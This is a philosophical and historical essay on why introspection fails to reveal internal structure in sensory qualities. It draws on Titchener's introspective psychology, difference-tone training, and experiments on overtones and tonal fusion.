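# Why introspection does not reveal the internal structure of sensory qualities

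## What it would mean for a sensory quality to have an internal structure

A sensory quality is the way a colour, tone, smell, taste or pain feels, such as the redness of red or the smell of coffee. Introspection is learning about one's current or very recent experience by attending to it. People who introspect can usually say a good deal about how a visual scene is laid out or how a melody goes, but almost nothing about what makes up a single sensory quality within either. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about why.

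Someone reading a black word on a white page while a piano chord sounds can distinguish many parts of her experience. The word is in the middle of what she sees, with white around it. Its letters are made of strokes, and the sound began before she reached the last letter. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) starts from much the same scene and points out that its contents are both distinct and related. The chord is a less clear case. A musician may hear three notes where someone else hears one full sound, and with some effort a listener may switch from one way of hearing it to the other.

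The blackness of the word is different again, in that the reader can say it is darker than the shadow near the binding and nothing like the white beside it, but cannot say what it consists of. Grasso and colleagues accept the same limit for red: people can tell it from orange and judge it closer to orange than to blue, but cannot decompose it. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, write that redness "just feels monolithically red". Both groups work on integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure of its physical basis and holds that every quality is a structure. The theory's usual method begins with introspection, but it cannot do so for colour, because introspection does not reveal the structure that the theory attributes to it.

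### Introspection and the felt character of experience

Few philosophers would count everything a person learns about her own mind as introspection. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror, for example, has not introspected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimal conditions: the process must aim at knowledge of a mind, only of one's own mind, and only of what is happening there now or happened a moment ago. Philosophers disagree about whether introspection detects a state that was already there, and whether it requires effort or attention. This dispute matters less for sensory qualities, because a person who tries to hear the notes in a chord is making an effort to attend on any of these views.

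In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Thomas Nagel (1974) wrote that a creature is conscious if "there is something it is like to be that organism". The felt character of an experience is what it is like to have it, in the usual phrase taken from Nagel. A sensory quality is one aspect of this felt character, also called "phenomenal character" or a "quale", among other names. Byrne, in *Sensory Qualities, Sensible Qualities, Sensational Qualities*, warns that it is hard to pin down under any name. Hendren and colleagues use "narrow qualia" for elementary contents that introspection cannot decompose further, as opposed to broad qualia such as the experience of a face. Because they define these contents as ones introspection cannot decompose, their definition is not evidence that the contents are simple.

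A further distinction is whether the quality belongs to the object or to the experience of it. When an egg looks cream, Byrne and Hilbert, in *Basic Sensible Qualities and the Structure of Appearance*, call the creaminess a sensible quality, a property that the egg appears to have. They distinguish it from any property of the experience of seeing the egg. Early psychologists often conflated the two and wrote as if sensations themselves were yellow or bitter.

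In *The Microstructure of Experience* (2019), Andrew Lee calls a property phenomenal if it characterises what it is like to have an experience, and introspectible if the person can know by introspection that her experience has it. These definitions do not guarantee that all phenomenal properties are introspectible. If some are not, an experience could have a hidden part that contributes to how it feels but that the person cannot pick out by introspection.

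### What the word "structure" covers

In *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, Lee and Fink say it is uncontroversial that experiences have structure, but they find little consensus on how to think about it. Their examples show why, since they include such different things as the hue, saturation and brightness of colours, the fall in visual acuity from the centre of the visual field to its edge, the differing magnitudes of pains, and the apparent flow of time. A person can be well informed about one of these and ignorant of another.

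A sensory quality has internal structure, in the sense that matters most, if it has parts. A part is an experience or felt feature that helps make up a larger experience, as the left half of the visual field helps make up the whole. Some philosophers want a stricter notion. Zoltan Jakab has proposed two tests for a constituent of an experience. The person must be able to discern the constituent, so that she can report it or respond to it, and she must be able to have it as an experience without the rest. Metzinger and Walde describe and criticise these tests in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*.

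Both tests cause trouble. If a constituent has to be discernible, hidden constituents are impossible by definition, so anyone who wants to leave the matter open has to drop the requirement. Metzinger and Walde argue that no colour can stand alone. They cite experiments with a Ganzfeld, a visual field filled with perfectly uniform light, in which colour typically fades within three to six minutes. After three minutes of adaptation, about 80 per cent of reports describe a field without colour, and in one of these studies 5 of 16 observers stopped seeing anything at all, even blackness. Metzinger and Walde conclude that red is an aspect of a larger visual whole and cannot be a building block that exists by itself. The evidence is a little weaker than that, since for the first minutes the observers did see a colour with nothing next to it. It does show that the standing-alone test is demanding,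 and the looser notion of a part does not require a part to stand alone.

A dimension is a respect in which qualities vary by degree. Colours vary in hue, saturation (roughly, vividness) and brightness, and the three-dimensional "colour solid" that arranges them this way is one of the successes of early introspective psychology. Having three dimensions does not mean that a colour has three ingredients, just as a stone has a weight and a temperature but neither is a piece of the stone. Metzinger and Walde add that nobody can experience a hue without some saturation and some brightness. The distinction between dimensions and internal structure is not perfectly sharp, because Lee is willing to count hidden aspects of an experience as hidden structure too, whether or not they are more basic than the whole. Still, a person who rates a colour on three scales describes the whole colour in three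 respects without saying whether anything makes it up.

Sensory qualities also resemble one another to different degrees. Crimson and magenta, for example, are more alike than either is like chartreuse. Lee's *Modeling Mental Qualities* describes the standard way to record such judgements, which is a quality space, a map on which nearer points represent more similar qualities. The nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz noticed that qualities can be compared in this way within a sense but not between senses. Yellow may be more like orange-red than like blue, but he thought it made no sense to ask whether sweet is more like blue or more like red. These similarities concern how a quality compares with others, and it is disputed whether they also reveal anything about its internal structure.

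Finally, people speak of structure when they mean the make-up of the stimulus or of the brain process. Byrne and Hilbert give an example in which the make-up of the stimulus does not match the felt quality. Light of a single wavelength, 589 nanometres, looks yellow. A suitable mixture of green light at 545 nanometres and red light at 670 looks exactly the same, a yellow with no red or green in it. So counting the components of the light cannot settle how many parts the experience has. Physiology alone is no better a guide. Human colour vision depends on three types of cone cell, and the wavelengths to which these are most sensitive look greenish-yellow, yellowish-green and bluish-violet, which nobody would pick as the basic colours from how they look.

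The dispute is about whether experiences have unnoticed parts that contribute to how they feel, so it does not help to point out that the brain process behind any experience has billions of components. As Lee notes, a physicalist, who thinks that experiences are at bottom physical, will agree that they have more structure than people can introspect, but may still deny that they have any felt parts beyond the ones people notice.

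A person can know a lot about a colour without knowing about any parts it may have. Someone looking at a ripe orange can tell that its colour is between red and yellow in hue, strongly saturated and fairly bright, and that it is closer to red than to blue. She will make these judgements quickly, and most other people will agree.

But two different accounts of orange fit everything she has said. On one, orange is a single quality that lies between red and yellow, as a town lies between two others, without containing a piece of either. On the other, it has a reddish part and a yellowish part, and it resembles red because orange and red have something in common. Jakab takes orange to be composed of red and yellow, while Byrne and Hilbert hold that it looks single although it is both reddish and yellowish. Everyone accepts that orange differs from the unique hues, which *Unique Hues* defines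 as hues that people experience as not being mixtures, such as a red that is neither bluish nor yellowish.

Colour scientists can place most browns on the same scales as orange, with less light. Yet C. A. Padgham and John Saunders, whom Michael Newall quotes, observed that browns "certainly do not look like this". So someone who has a colour experience may be surprised to learn its correct position on those scales.

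### How introspection can fall short

If a sensory quality has parts that people fail to report, introspection may have missed them, got them wrong, or changed the quality being examined. These failures call for different evidence.

Two old philosophical theses help to distinguish failing to notice something about a mental state from being mistaken about it. Introspection is infallible about a state if a person who judges that she is in that state cannot be mistaken. A state is self-intimating if a person who is in it cannot fail to judge that she is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these implications run in opposite directions, so a philosopher can accept either thesis without the other. For example, she might hold that all of a person's introspective judgements about her pain are true, but that the person never makes judgements about many features of it. If a sensory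 quality had a part that introspection missed, this would refute the claim that such parts are self-intimating, but not the claim that introspection is infallible about them.

The reader's exact words therefore matter. If she says "I find no parts in this black", her report is true even if her search has missed some. If she says "this black has no parts", she claims more than her search has shown, and she is wrong if hidden parts exist. Writers who report that a quality is simple often move from the first statement to the second.

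The best-known example of plain error is the edge of vision. Daniel Dennett, Susan Blackmore and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that most people believe they see a broad, stable region clearly, when they see clearly only a small patch, one or two degrees of visual arc across, that moves with the eye. Readers can try this by fixing their gaze on one word and attempting to read the text three lines below it. If these writers are right, people hold a false belief about their visual experience rather than merely overlooking a feature of it. The question remains unsettled because no measure exists that all sides would accept over a person's own report.

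The charge that introspection alters its object goes back to Auguste Comte, who argued in 1830 that a thinker cannot divide himself in two, one half reasoning while the other observes. William James, among others, conceded that simultaneous observation was a problem and recommended looking back immediately afterwards. Franz Brentano distinguished observation, which takes full attention and so disturbs what it observes, from the incidental awareness people have of their mental acts while attending to something else. Wilhelm Wundt worried less about simple perceptions, claiming that seeing red is more or less the same whether or not one introspects it. He also saw that a person who looks back from memory cannot discover new elements and may bring in foreign ones by association.

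Wundt may well be right about red, but the chord is a harder case. If the listener attends closely, she may hear the middle note, which she did not notice a moment ago. Either the note was already part of her experience and attention revealed it, or attention replaced that experience with one that has more parts. Her report fits both descriptions, and she cannot easily decide between them from memory, because she now remembers the earlier sound knowing that the note was in it.

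### The rival answers

Three accounts are on offer of what the reader's silence about the blackness means, and all of them predict that silence.

The oldest explanation is that sensory qualities have no parts. John Locke held that the ideas which colour, cold or the smell of a rose produce in the mind are simple, each with "nothing but one uniform Appearance". The philosopher Barry Dainton, in a passage that Lee quotes, says that the only parts an object of experience has are those "manifest in the experience itself". On this account, sensory qualities seem simple in introspection because they are simple. This would also explain why nobody can describe redness to a person who has never seen it, since redness has no parts to describe.

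The opposing account is that qualities have parts that introspection misses. Lee compares an experience to an image built up from many photographic layers. A viewer sees one picture and cannot single out the layers, but removing one would change how the picture looks. He argues that philosophy cannot rule out hidden parts, and thinks researchers do not yet have the tools to test whether they exist. Grasso and colleagues go further and conjecture that each colour corresponds to a definite causal structure, which they call a kernel, though they present this as a research programme still to be carried out. Roelofs (2020), in *Are Constitutive Panpsychists Hoist by their Own Petard?*, considers the view that human minds contain innumerable simple experiences which are present to introspection only "en masse". Someone could also accept hidden parts for some qualities but not others, such as for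 flavours but not for colours.

On the remaining account, the question rests on a confusion. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) argues that the ordinary idea of a quale, a private and directly known property that is simple and beyond description, is so confused that it refers to nothing. He accepts that conscious experience is real and has properties, but denies that any of them are special in the way the tradition supposes. If he is right, the question of whether redness is simple or compound is about something that does not exist.

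Less drastic versions also reject some part of the question. Byrne and Hilbert suspect that sensations with qualities of their own are a myth. They look for structure in how experience represents things, perhaps representing chocolate as both bitter and sweet. Another version holds that a quality is nothing more than its relations to all other qualities, so a complete map of similarities would leave no internal structure to investigate. Hendren and colleagues object that relations alone may not determine what makes each quality the one it is. Their objection has force only if there is something about red apart from its place among the colours, which a defender of the purely relational view will not grant.

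## Reports from the trained observers of early experimental psychology

From about 1880 until the 1920s, psychologists in Germany and the United States studied sensory qualities by putting people in quiet or darkened rooms, showing them colours or playing them tones, and asking them to describe the experience. Many of these observers had practised for months or years. If patient attention can find parts in a sensory quality, these people were the most likely to find them.

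### Answering Comte in the laboratory

The founders of these laboratories had to deal with Comte's objection to self-observation, and the replies of Brentano and James were of limited use for analyzing a sensory quality into parts. Brentano appealed to our incidental awareness of experience, but looking for parts in a red requires the deliberate observation that Comte objected to. James's method of looking back gives the observer time, but she then examines a remembered red, and Wundt doubted that memory could reveal anything new.

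Wundt, who founded the first formal psychology laboratory in 1879, treated psychology as the science of immediate experience in *Outlines of Psychology* (1907). But according to Schwitzgebel (2004), in *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended*, Wundt believed that "inner perception" threw light on only a limited range of mental phenomena, mainly simple processes, such as sensations, that an experimenter can repeatedly produce with a controlled stimulus. He studied language, myth and custom through what communities had produced. Focusing introspection on repeatable processes partly answers Comte's objection, because an observer who misses something on one trial can look for it on the next instead of having to recall it.

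Edward Bradford Titchener, who trained with Wundt and became the leading introspective psychologist in the United States, extended the method. In *A Text-Book of Psychology* (1910), he argued that introspection is ordinary scientific observation applied to a different subject. He defined an experiment as an observation that people can repeat, isolate and vary. In one of his examples, an observer adjusts the red and blue on a spinning disc until it matches a violet disc. In another, someone strikes a chord and the observer says how many tones it contains. Titchener saw practically no difference between these tasks and counting the swings of a pendulum.

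Titchener admitted that emotions are harder to observe, since anger disappears when the angry person examines it. In 1896 he had dismissed all observation of a process still under way as worthless and told observers to wait until it was over. By 1910 he regarded this as a rule for beginners. He thought an observer could report on the first stage of an experience, then repeat the experiment to report on each later stage. A practised observer could take notes during the experience, as a microscopist does without lifting his eye from the instrument. Schwitzgebel finds Titchener "not entirely convincing" on this point. The problem matters less for colours than for anger, because a patch of red does not disappear when someone looks at it closely. The worry about colours is the same as with the chord, that close attention might add something that was not there before.

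### What Titchener asked of an observer

In 1896, Titchener instructed observers to attend as closely as possible to whatever produced a sensation, recall the sensation vividly once the stimulus had gone, and dictate a description to an assistant. They were to put aside any hope of a particular result and work only when they felt rested, comfortable and good-tempered. He recommended short sessions at the same hour each day, preferably in the morning and not straight after a meal. Since nobody can be sure of meeting all these conditions, he relied on the average of many trials.

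Titchener also worried that observers lacked the words to describe experience precisely. He compared an experience to a fresco painted in great sweeps of colour, and a description to a copy in mosaic, which requires very small stones. He counted about twenty-five ordinary names for the colours of the spectrum, including purples, whereas an observer under test could distinguish about 150. But a shortage of words cannot fully explain why people are unable to say what redness is made of, because his observers could compare and order shades that had no names and still reported no parts in them.

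The rule that most separated trained observers from everyone else was that they had to describe their sensations rather than the object or stimulus. People normally describe things, saying that the lemon is yellow or that the piano is out of tune. Titchener called it the stimulus error when an observer did this. In *The Schema of Introspection* (1912), he allowed that the error does little harm in colour matching, where it hardly matters whether the observer thinks she is comparing sensations or pieces of coloured paper. In other work he thought it subtle, pervasive and serious.

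His rule of 1896 fits awkwardly with this, because it required observers to attend to the stimulus to make the sensation clearer. An observer could obey both rules by looking closely at the paper and then describing only how it looked, but that would be difficult for a beginner. A listener could easily go wrong with the chord, since "three" is the correct number of notes whatever the listener's experience was like.

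Titchener relied on the same distinction to defend introspection. A critic had pointed out that observers who see letters for a fraction of a second report some that were never there and miss others that were. Titchener replied that such a report may be wildly wrong about the letters and still describe the observer's experience accurately. He was right that these are separate matters, but this meant that experimenters could not use the stimulus, their only independent check, to verify reports of experience. They could know that a pianist had played three notes and still not know whether a listener who reported one sound, or three, had described her experience accurately.

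### Elements and their attributes

Titchener wanted psychology to do for experience what chemistry had done for matter. In his method, the psychologist goes over an experience repeatedly "until his analysis can go no further". Titchener sorted the elements that remain into sensations, images and affections (the elements of emotion). The psychologist then studies how the elements combine, and finally explains the results by the accompanying processes in the nervous system.

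Titchener counted a mental process as an element only if it stayed the same however long the observer tried to analyse it and however refined her method. The taste of lemonade failed this test because he could analyse it into sweet and acid tastes, a scent, a temperature and a pricking on the skin. Colours passed, and he wrote that introspection cannot analyse an orange-red into a red and an orange, or a pink into a red and a white. He knew that mixing red and white makes pink, but that is a fact about lights or paints. Other psychologists thought they could find components in some colours, and Brentano and the physiologist Ewald Hering disagreed over whether green contains any.

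Titchener saw a difficulty here. If elements are absolutely simple, it is hard to understand how one can be more like a second than a third. His answer was that chemical elements also resist analysis and yet have properties, such as conducting electricity or reflecting light, by which chemists sort them into metals and non-metals. Sensations have attributes in the same way, and every sensation has at least four:

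- Quality is what gives the sensation its name, such as cold, blue or salt.
- Intensity is its strength, as when one sound is louder than another of the same pitch.
- Clearness is how far it stands out in consciousness. Someone absorbed in her work may still have sensations of the tones that a colleague is sounding in the next room, but they are obscure.
- Duration is how it rises, holds and fades in time.

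Colours and pressures also have extent. A colour shrunk to a pinpoint still takes up some room, and without any extent there would be no colour. Titchener divided the quality of colours into hue, tint (how light or dark) and chroma (how saturated). He arranged the colours in a double pyramid, with white and black at the two points, the greys along the line between them, and red, yellow, green and blue at the corners of the square where the two halves meet.

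All of these are dimensions, so listing them does not identify any parts. They also do not fully explain why simple things resemble one another. A pale blue and a pale pink may be alike because they share a tint. But red and orange-red can have the same tint and chroma and differ only in hue, and no further attribute explains why their hues are so close. Titchener put them near each other on a line, which records the likeness without explaining it.

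Titchener did not think the list of attributes was final. Low notes sound massive and high notes sound small and sharp, so some psychologists concluded that tones have volume, in the sense of size. Others said that a deep note reminds the listener of large, soft things, and that she mistakes this visual association for an attribute of the tone. Specialists had also told Titchener that pitch, which seems to most people to be a single attribute, is really the unanalysed result of three.

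### Whether an element could have hidden parts

These examples show that Titchener did not treat a first impression of simplicity as decisive. He wrote that a person who thinks she is observing a simple sensation may really be observing a complex process whose parts have occurred together so often that they now seem to be one. Further work might separate them. He expected psychologists to revise the list of elements for years, and warned his readers not to be dogmatic about it.

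But only more introspection could change the verdict that a sensation was an element. Studying the stimulus could not, because the make-up of a light or sound is not the make-up of the sensation. Studying the brain could not either. Titchener explained sensations by the nervous processes that accompany them, but he insisted that reference to the body "does not add one iota to the data of psychology". The discovery of a new sense organ might suggest a sensation to look for, but an observer would still have to find it. If every trained observer failed to analyse the sensation of orange, it would therefore remain an element, whatever physicists and physiologists discovered.

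Titchener's test detects only parts that observers can find with enough patience, so it could never have revealed a permanently hidden part. Yet he moves from describing the elements as processes that "resist analysis" to calling them "absolutely simple in nature". His evidence supports the second description only if introspection would eventually find any parts that existed.

Titchener would probably have answered that a part nobody can find is no part of experience. He thought that psychologists who invent an unconscious mind to fill the gaps in the conscious one have left fact for fiction. But his account of clearness makes this answer harder to defend. He accepted that a person absorbed in her work has obscure sensations of tone that she is not picking out. She could pick them out if she stopped working, so they are not strictly hidden. However, if sensations can be more or less obscure,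 he needs a reason why none could be too obscure for any observer to single out, and the definition of an element does not provide one.

Titchener took chemistry as his model. Chemists called a substance an element when their methods could not break it down, and they were right to do so. Physicists later found by other means that atoms have internal structure, which explains why elements fall into families with similar properties. This is no evidence that colours have internal structure too, but it does show that something can have internal structure even if a particular method cannot divide it.

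### Counting the elements

The best-known product of Titchener's approach is his count of elementary sensations. In an 1896 textbook he added up all those that observers had distinguished and arrived at more than 42,415. This included 30,850 for the eye, 11,550 for the ear, four for the tongue (sweet, bitter, acid and salt) and four for the skin (pressure, pain, heat and cold). He put a question mark for the nose because nobody knew how many smells there were. Accounts of his work often give slightly higher figures, with 32,820 for the eye, 11,600 for the ear and about 44,000 in all, presumably from the revised edition of 1899. By 1910 he put the visual elements alone at about 35,000.

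Observers described few of these sensations one by one. To count the hues, the experimenter projected two identical spectra on a wall, one above the other, and covered each with a black screen that had a narrow slit. The observer moved the lower slit until its colour looked just different from the upper one, then moved the upper slit until its colour looked just different from the lower one, and so on along the whole spectrum. This gave about 150 steps, including the purples. Spinning discs with more and more white on a black ground gave about 700 steps of brightness, and pairs of tuning forks, one slightly weighted to lower its pitch, gave about 11,000 tones.

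Titchener estimated that people can distinguish about 200 lighter and darker versions of each of the 150 hues. Multiplying the two gives 30,000, which is most of the visual total. So the inventory mainly measures how finely people can tell sensations apart. An observer could do everything the slit experiment required without having any view about what a colour is made of. The conclusion that each distinguishable colour is simple rests on the separate claim that nobody can analyse it.

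The gap between Titchener's total and the far smaller one from Oswald Külpe, a pupil of Wundt who taught at Würzburg, does not prove that trained introspectors could not agree on the most basic facts, although a popular story treats it as proof. Titchener knew the rival work, since he had translated Külpe's *Outlines of Psychology* (1901), which first appeared in German in 1893 and in English in 1895. The totals depend partly on what is counted. If Titchener had counted 150 hues and 700 brightnesses and left out their combinations, his figure would have dropped from 42,415 to 12,415 without any observer changing a report. A disagreement would damage the method only if careful observers with the same apparatus found very different numbers of steps, and comparing grand totals does not establish that.

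The counts show that psychologists had no agreed way of deciding what to count as one element. Titchener acknowledged in 1910 that the lists of attributes in different textbooks seldom matched in all details, and in 1912 that psychologists did not yet agree on the nature and number of the elements.

### Learning to hear a difference tone

Titchener tried to resolve disagreement among observers by training them. He thought the average new student "simply not competent" to observe in quantitative work, just as a chemist would not trust an untrained assistant with more than the simplest measurements. Wundt reputedly refused data from anyone who had made fewer than 10,000 laboratory introspections. Between 1901 and 1905 Titchener published a laboratory manual of some 1,600 pages, with exercises and separate parts for student and instructor.

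One exercise concerns difference tones. When two tones sound together, a listener can sometimes hear a third, usually fainter, whose pitch corresponds to the difference between their frequencies. When two flutes play notes of 1,396.9 and 1,046.5 hertz, for example, a listener may also hear a note near 350 hertz. The usual explanation is that the ear creates this note by distorting the sound it receives, much as an overloaded amplifier does.

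As Schwitzgebel describes the exercise, the student begins with two whistles, at 1,584 and 1,980 hertz. Their difference tone, at 396 hertz, is two octaves below the lower whistle, and Titchener expected beginners to hear it easily. The student repeats the pair until she is satisfied, then moves on to 1,584 and 2,376 hertz, whose difference tone is loud and one octave below the lower whistle. She then works through the other intervals in an octave, and after that tries quieter and shorter tones. To check her, the instructor can sound several tones and ask which is closest to the one she says she hears. Finally, she listens for fainter tones that follow other formulas, such as twice the lower frequency minus the upper, which gives 1,188 hertz for the first pair of whistles. Titchener expected only limited success with these.

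This teaching method is sensible because the student moves from easy cases to hard ones and the instructor can correct her. The check on pitch also makes it unlikely that she is just agreeing with her teacher, at least when she has not worked out the answer beforehand. By the end she can probably hear tones she would have missed a week earlier.

Schwitzgebel doubts, though, that the student is introspecting while she does this. To him it feels just like listening for a faint sound in the room. He still counts it as introspective training because a newcomer's experience of a musical interval is too complicated for her to describe, and the exercise gives her words and something to look for when she later tries. On this view, trained musicians already have some of the skills of a trained introspector.

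The harder problem is whether practice put the difference tone into the student's experience or only improved her judgement of it. Schwitzgebel finds both extremes unattractive. Knowledge probably affects what people hear, especially when they are listening for something, but training also seems likely to uncover some of the experience rather than create all of it. If so, practice narrows a gap between the experience and the person's knowledge of it. The student would choose the correct pitch on either account, so her choice cannot show how much of the change was in her experience and how much was in her judgement.

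Other exercises made the risk of implanting an experience more obvious. Titchener showed students line drawings that can look solid in more than one way and asked how they changed as the eye moved along each line. When Schwitzgebel tried this, his impressions were disorganised at first. After he read what Titchener said observers usually see, his impressions mostly fitted that pattern, and he could not tell whether he was judging his experience better or the description had changed it. With another set of figures, Titchener asked students to look for illusions and told them not to be satisfied with their first discovery. Such an instruction will help observers notice what they have overlooked, but it will also encourage them to keep looking when there is nothing left to find.

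Titchener had no satisfactory rule for deciding when to believe a student who reported hearing no difference tone. In *Titchener's Introspective Training Manual*, Schwitzgebel points out that experienced listeners sometimes report many further difference tones, and asks what to say about an expert who firmly denies hearing one of them. She could plausibly have missed it, but it would be wrong to assume that she must have. Measuring activity in the auditory parts of the brain would help only if scientists already knew which activity goes with which experience, and to learn that they might first have to know whether to trust denials like hers. Titchener sometimes called an unreported tone absent and sometimes undetected, but mostly wrote, ambiguously, that the observer did not "hear" it.

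A report that red has no parts is a denial of the same kind, but the observer of red can't be trained in the same way. An instructor can calculate from two frequencies which difference tone a student should hear. Nobody has a formula for the parts that an observer of red should notice, so nobody could design the graded exercises or tell her when she had got one right.

Practice without such an answer key has a poor record, judging by Titchener's work on the "flight of colours", the series of afterimages that follows a bright light. An observer sat in a dark room for five minutes, stared for twenty seconds at the bar between two bright window panes, then closed his eyes and reported what he saw over the next few minutes. Titchener wrote that unpractised reports were "a mere chaos" but that observers soon agreed on roughly the sequence blue, green, yellow, red, blue and green. But he had told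 them to repeat the experiment until they gave similar reports every time. Paul Homuth, who demanded several months of practice, reported in 1913 that the centre of the image was mainly blue alternating with reddish or pinkish shades, and turned brownish-yellow at the end. William Berry reviewed the literature in 1922 and concluded that there was no consistent sequence, while V. M. Robertson and G. A. Fry reported in 1937 that their observers agreed with one another and roughly with Titchener.

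When Schwitzgebel tried it in 2009, he saw white, lavender, brilliant red and a blackish blue, but no green, and he could not believe that he had overlooked a vivid green. As a fair test, he has proposed giving observers the practice without any expectation about the order of colours and seeing whether their reports converge. He says psychologists dropped the matter without settling it.

### Where observers agreed and why the method declined

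Early introspective psychology produced some lasting agreement. Schwitzgebel credits it with the colour solid and with measurements of how much a stimulus must change before people notice a difference. He thinks much of what scientists know about the structure of sensory experience goes back to a fairly small number of careful observers from this period. These observers agreed where an experimenter could change the stimulus by a known amount and ask whether the sensation had changed, but they reached no agreement on the dimensions of emotion, the nature of attention or the existence of "imageless thought".

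The dispute over imageless thought lacked that kind of control. Observers in Külpe's laboratory reported that they sometimes had thoughts, for instance while answering a question, without any accompanying sensation or image. Titchener's observers at Cornell tended to find faint images or bodily feelings in such cases. Titchener could say that the Würzburg observers had stopped their analysis too early, and they could say that his observers had introduced images that played no part in the thinking. More training did not help, because each laboratory trained its own observers and might have been teaching them what to find. Titchener wrote, about a different controversy, that psychology needed many observers with all degrees of training, some prejudiced for a method and some against it. Schwitzgebel thinks this was good advice that Titchener seldom followed, since he generally preferred the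 judgement of his own people.

From 1913 onwards, John B. Watson and other behaviourists argued that introspective psychology had sunk into quarrels between rival experts that nobody could resolve. They wanted a science of stimulus and response that could help people change behaviour. Gestalt psychologists held that people ordinarily experience organised wholes. They kept introspection but rejected Titchener's kind of training, arguing that it taught observers to attend to sensory fragments and ignore the whole. Schwitzgebel thinks both criticisms have some merit, and adds that the training was very tedious.

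The behaviourists' complaint was strongest for thought and emotion, and it does little to discredit the work on colours and tones. The Gestalt criticism is more relevant to sensory qualities. If a trained observer picks out a component in what others experience as a single whole, her training may have given her an experience with more parts than theirs. Her report would then be accurate but tell them little about their own experience.

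By the 1930s introspective research had moved to the margins, and the cognitive psychologists who later displaced the behaviourists mostly shared their low opinion of it. Even psychologists who now take introspection seriously rarely train anyone for more than a few minutes. Hearing researchers still sometimes teach listeners to pick out single tones from a complex sound, an exercise like Titchener's, though they do not usually call it introspection.

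## Experiments with mixed tones, touches, smells and flavours

Experimenters can check an observer's account of a mixture because they know what went into it. If they strike two tuning forks together or mix three perfumes, they can compare the observer's report with the actual components. They have no such check for an observer's account of red.

Psychologists have used such recipes in two ways. Sometimes they present a mixture and ask observers how many ingredients it has, or which ones. At other times they start with a perception they suspect is compound, ask observers to analyse it into simpler sensations, and then try to recreate the perception by producing those sensations in other ways. According to *The Synthetic Experiment* (2017), Titchener's laboratory at Cornell began such reconstructions in 1900 and treated a successful one as confirming the analysis.

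Scoring an observer's answers against a mixture's known components can misrepresent what she distinguished. A musician may recognise an octave as a whole, much as people recognise a face, remember that octaves contain two notes, and answer "two" without having distinguished either note. Conversely, someone may notice something sharp in a smell but be marked wrong because she cannot name it. Titchener (1901), in *Experimental Psychology*, told students that an experiment was "not a test of power or faculty or capacity" but a dissection of consciousness, and that rivalry between partners would ruin their introspection. Later experimenters have mostly ignored this advice and counted correct answers.

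### Overtones in a single note

A note on a piano sounds like a single sound with one pitch, but the string vibrates as a whole and also in halves, thirds, quarters and so on, all at once. A string tuned to 128 hertz therefore also produces tones at 256, 384, 512 and 640 hertz. Acousticians call all these tones, including the one at 128 hertz, partials. The lowest is the fundamental and the others are overtones. The number and strength of the overtones largely explain why a violin and a flute sound different on the same note.

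Helmholtz showed that people can learn to hear some of the overtones in a note. In one demonstration, the listener first hears an overtone played softly on its own, then hears the full note while keeping the overtone's pitch in mind, and may now notice the overtone in the note. Helmholtz also gave listeners resonators, hollow globes that strengthen a single pitch when held to the ear.

Helmholtz changed his mind about why it is difficult to hear the overtones in a note. In the first three editions of his book on tone, he argued that people hear a group of sensations as a unit because they habitually take it as the sign of one object, such as a violin. He later argued that listeners can pick out an overtone only if they have already heard it separately. Külpe rejected the earlier explanation. If it were correct, a listener who picked out an overtone should stop hearing the sound as a violin,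 which nobody had observed, and musicians should find the analysis harder than people who cannot tell one instrument from another. Külpe also thought that the later rule had exceptions.

Külpe also reported that listeners find some overtones more easily than others. In an organ pipe sounding at 128 hertz, they detect the partial at 640 hertz more easily than the one at 512, although it is further from the fundamental. The partial at 512 hertz is two octaves above the fundamental, and tones one or two octaves apart blend especially well.

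In 1964, the Dutch researcher Reinier Plomp measured how many partials listeners could hear individually in a complex tone with twelve partials. Listeners could switch between this tone and two simple tones. One simple tone matched a partial and the other lay midway between two partials, and the listener had to say which belonged to the complex tone. A listener who could not hear the partial could only guess. Listeners succeeded with roughly the first five to seven partials.

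The ear probably sets this limit. Helmholtz thought that the fibres of the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue in the inner ear, vibrated independently like stretched strings, each tuned to its own pitch. Physiologists no longer think so, but they agree that different places on the membrane respond best to different frequencies. The first two partials of a note are an octave apart and affect well-separated places. The tenth and eleventh are less than two semitones apart, so the places they affect overlap, and the ear does not fully separate them.

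Listeners can hear out higher partials, up to about the tenth, if the experimenter switches one partial on and off while the others continue. The switching directs attention to that partial, but it also makes the partial less likely to blend with its neighbours. Hearing the pulsed partial therefore does not show that it was a distinct part of the listener's experience when the note was steady. Helmholtz's soft preliminary tone leaves the note unchanged, but it gives the listener a definite expectation about what she will hear.

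Overtones that nobody picks out still affect how a note sounds. Külpe pointed out that a low note rich in overtones seems higher than a tuning fork sounding the same fundamental. He concluded that every unheard overtone contributes something to the impression, and was willing to call such components unconscious in this limited sense. His evidence shows that the overtones affect the experience, but not whether they are present in it as parts.

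### Two tones heard as one

The German philosopher Carl Stumpf studied the simpler case of two tones sounded together. He asked listeners, many of them unmusical, whether they heard one tone or two. Two tones an octave apart sounded most like one, and he called this blending fusion. He distinguished five degrees of it:

| Degree of fusion | Interval | Ratio of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | Octave | 1:2 |
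| 2 | Fifth | 2:3 |
| 3 | Fourth | 3:4 |
| 4 | Thirds and sixths | 4:5, 5:6, 3:5, 5:8 |
| 5 (weakest) | Seconds, sevenths and the remaining intervals | for example 8:9 and 8:15 |

Stumpf is usually reported to have found that about 75 per cent of unmusical listeners heard the octave as one tone, 50 per cent the fifth, 33 per cent the fourth and 25 per cent the thirds. Külpe found that even musically educated people cannot always separate the notes of an octave, while unmusical people usually hear two tones in a major seventh. Much later, experimenters played listeners single tones and pairs of tones at twelve different intervals and asked whether they heard one tone or two. Listeners again made the most errors with the octave.

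Some intervals fuse more than others partly because their notes share more partials. If two piano strings sound at 200 and 400 hertz, every partial of the upper note coincides with a partial of the lower one, and a single string with unusually strong even-numbered partials would sound much the same. In a fifth, only half of the upper note's partials coincide with partials of the lower note. In a fourth a third of them do, and in a major third a quarter. Shared partials cannot be the whole explanation, because Titchener reported the same order of fusion for simple tones, which have no overtones. But they do make answers harder to score. A listener who answers "one" to the octave is wrong about the number of strings but may have described the sound reasonably, so what counts as an ingredient depends on how the experimenter made the mixture.

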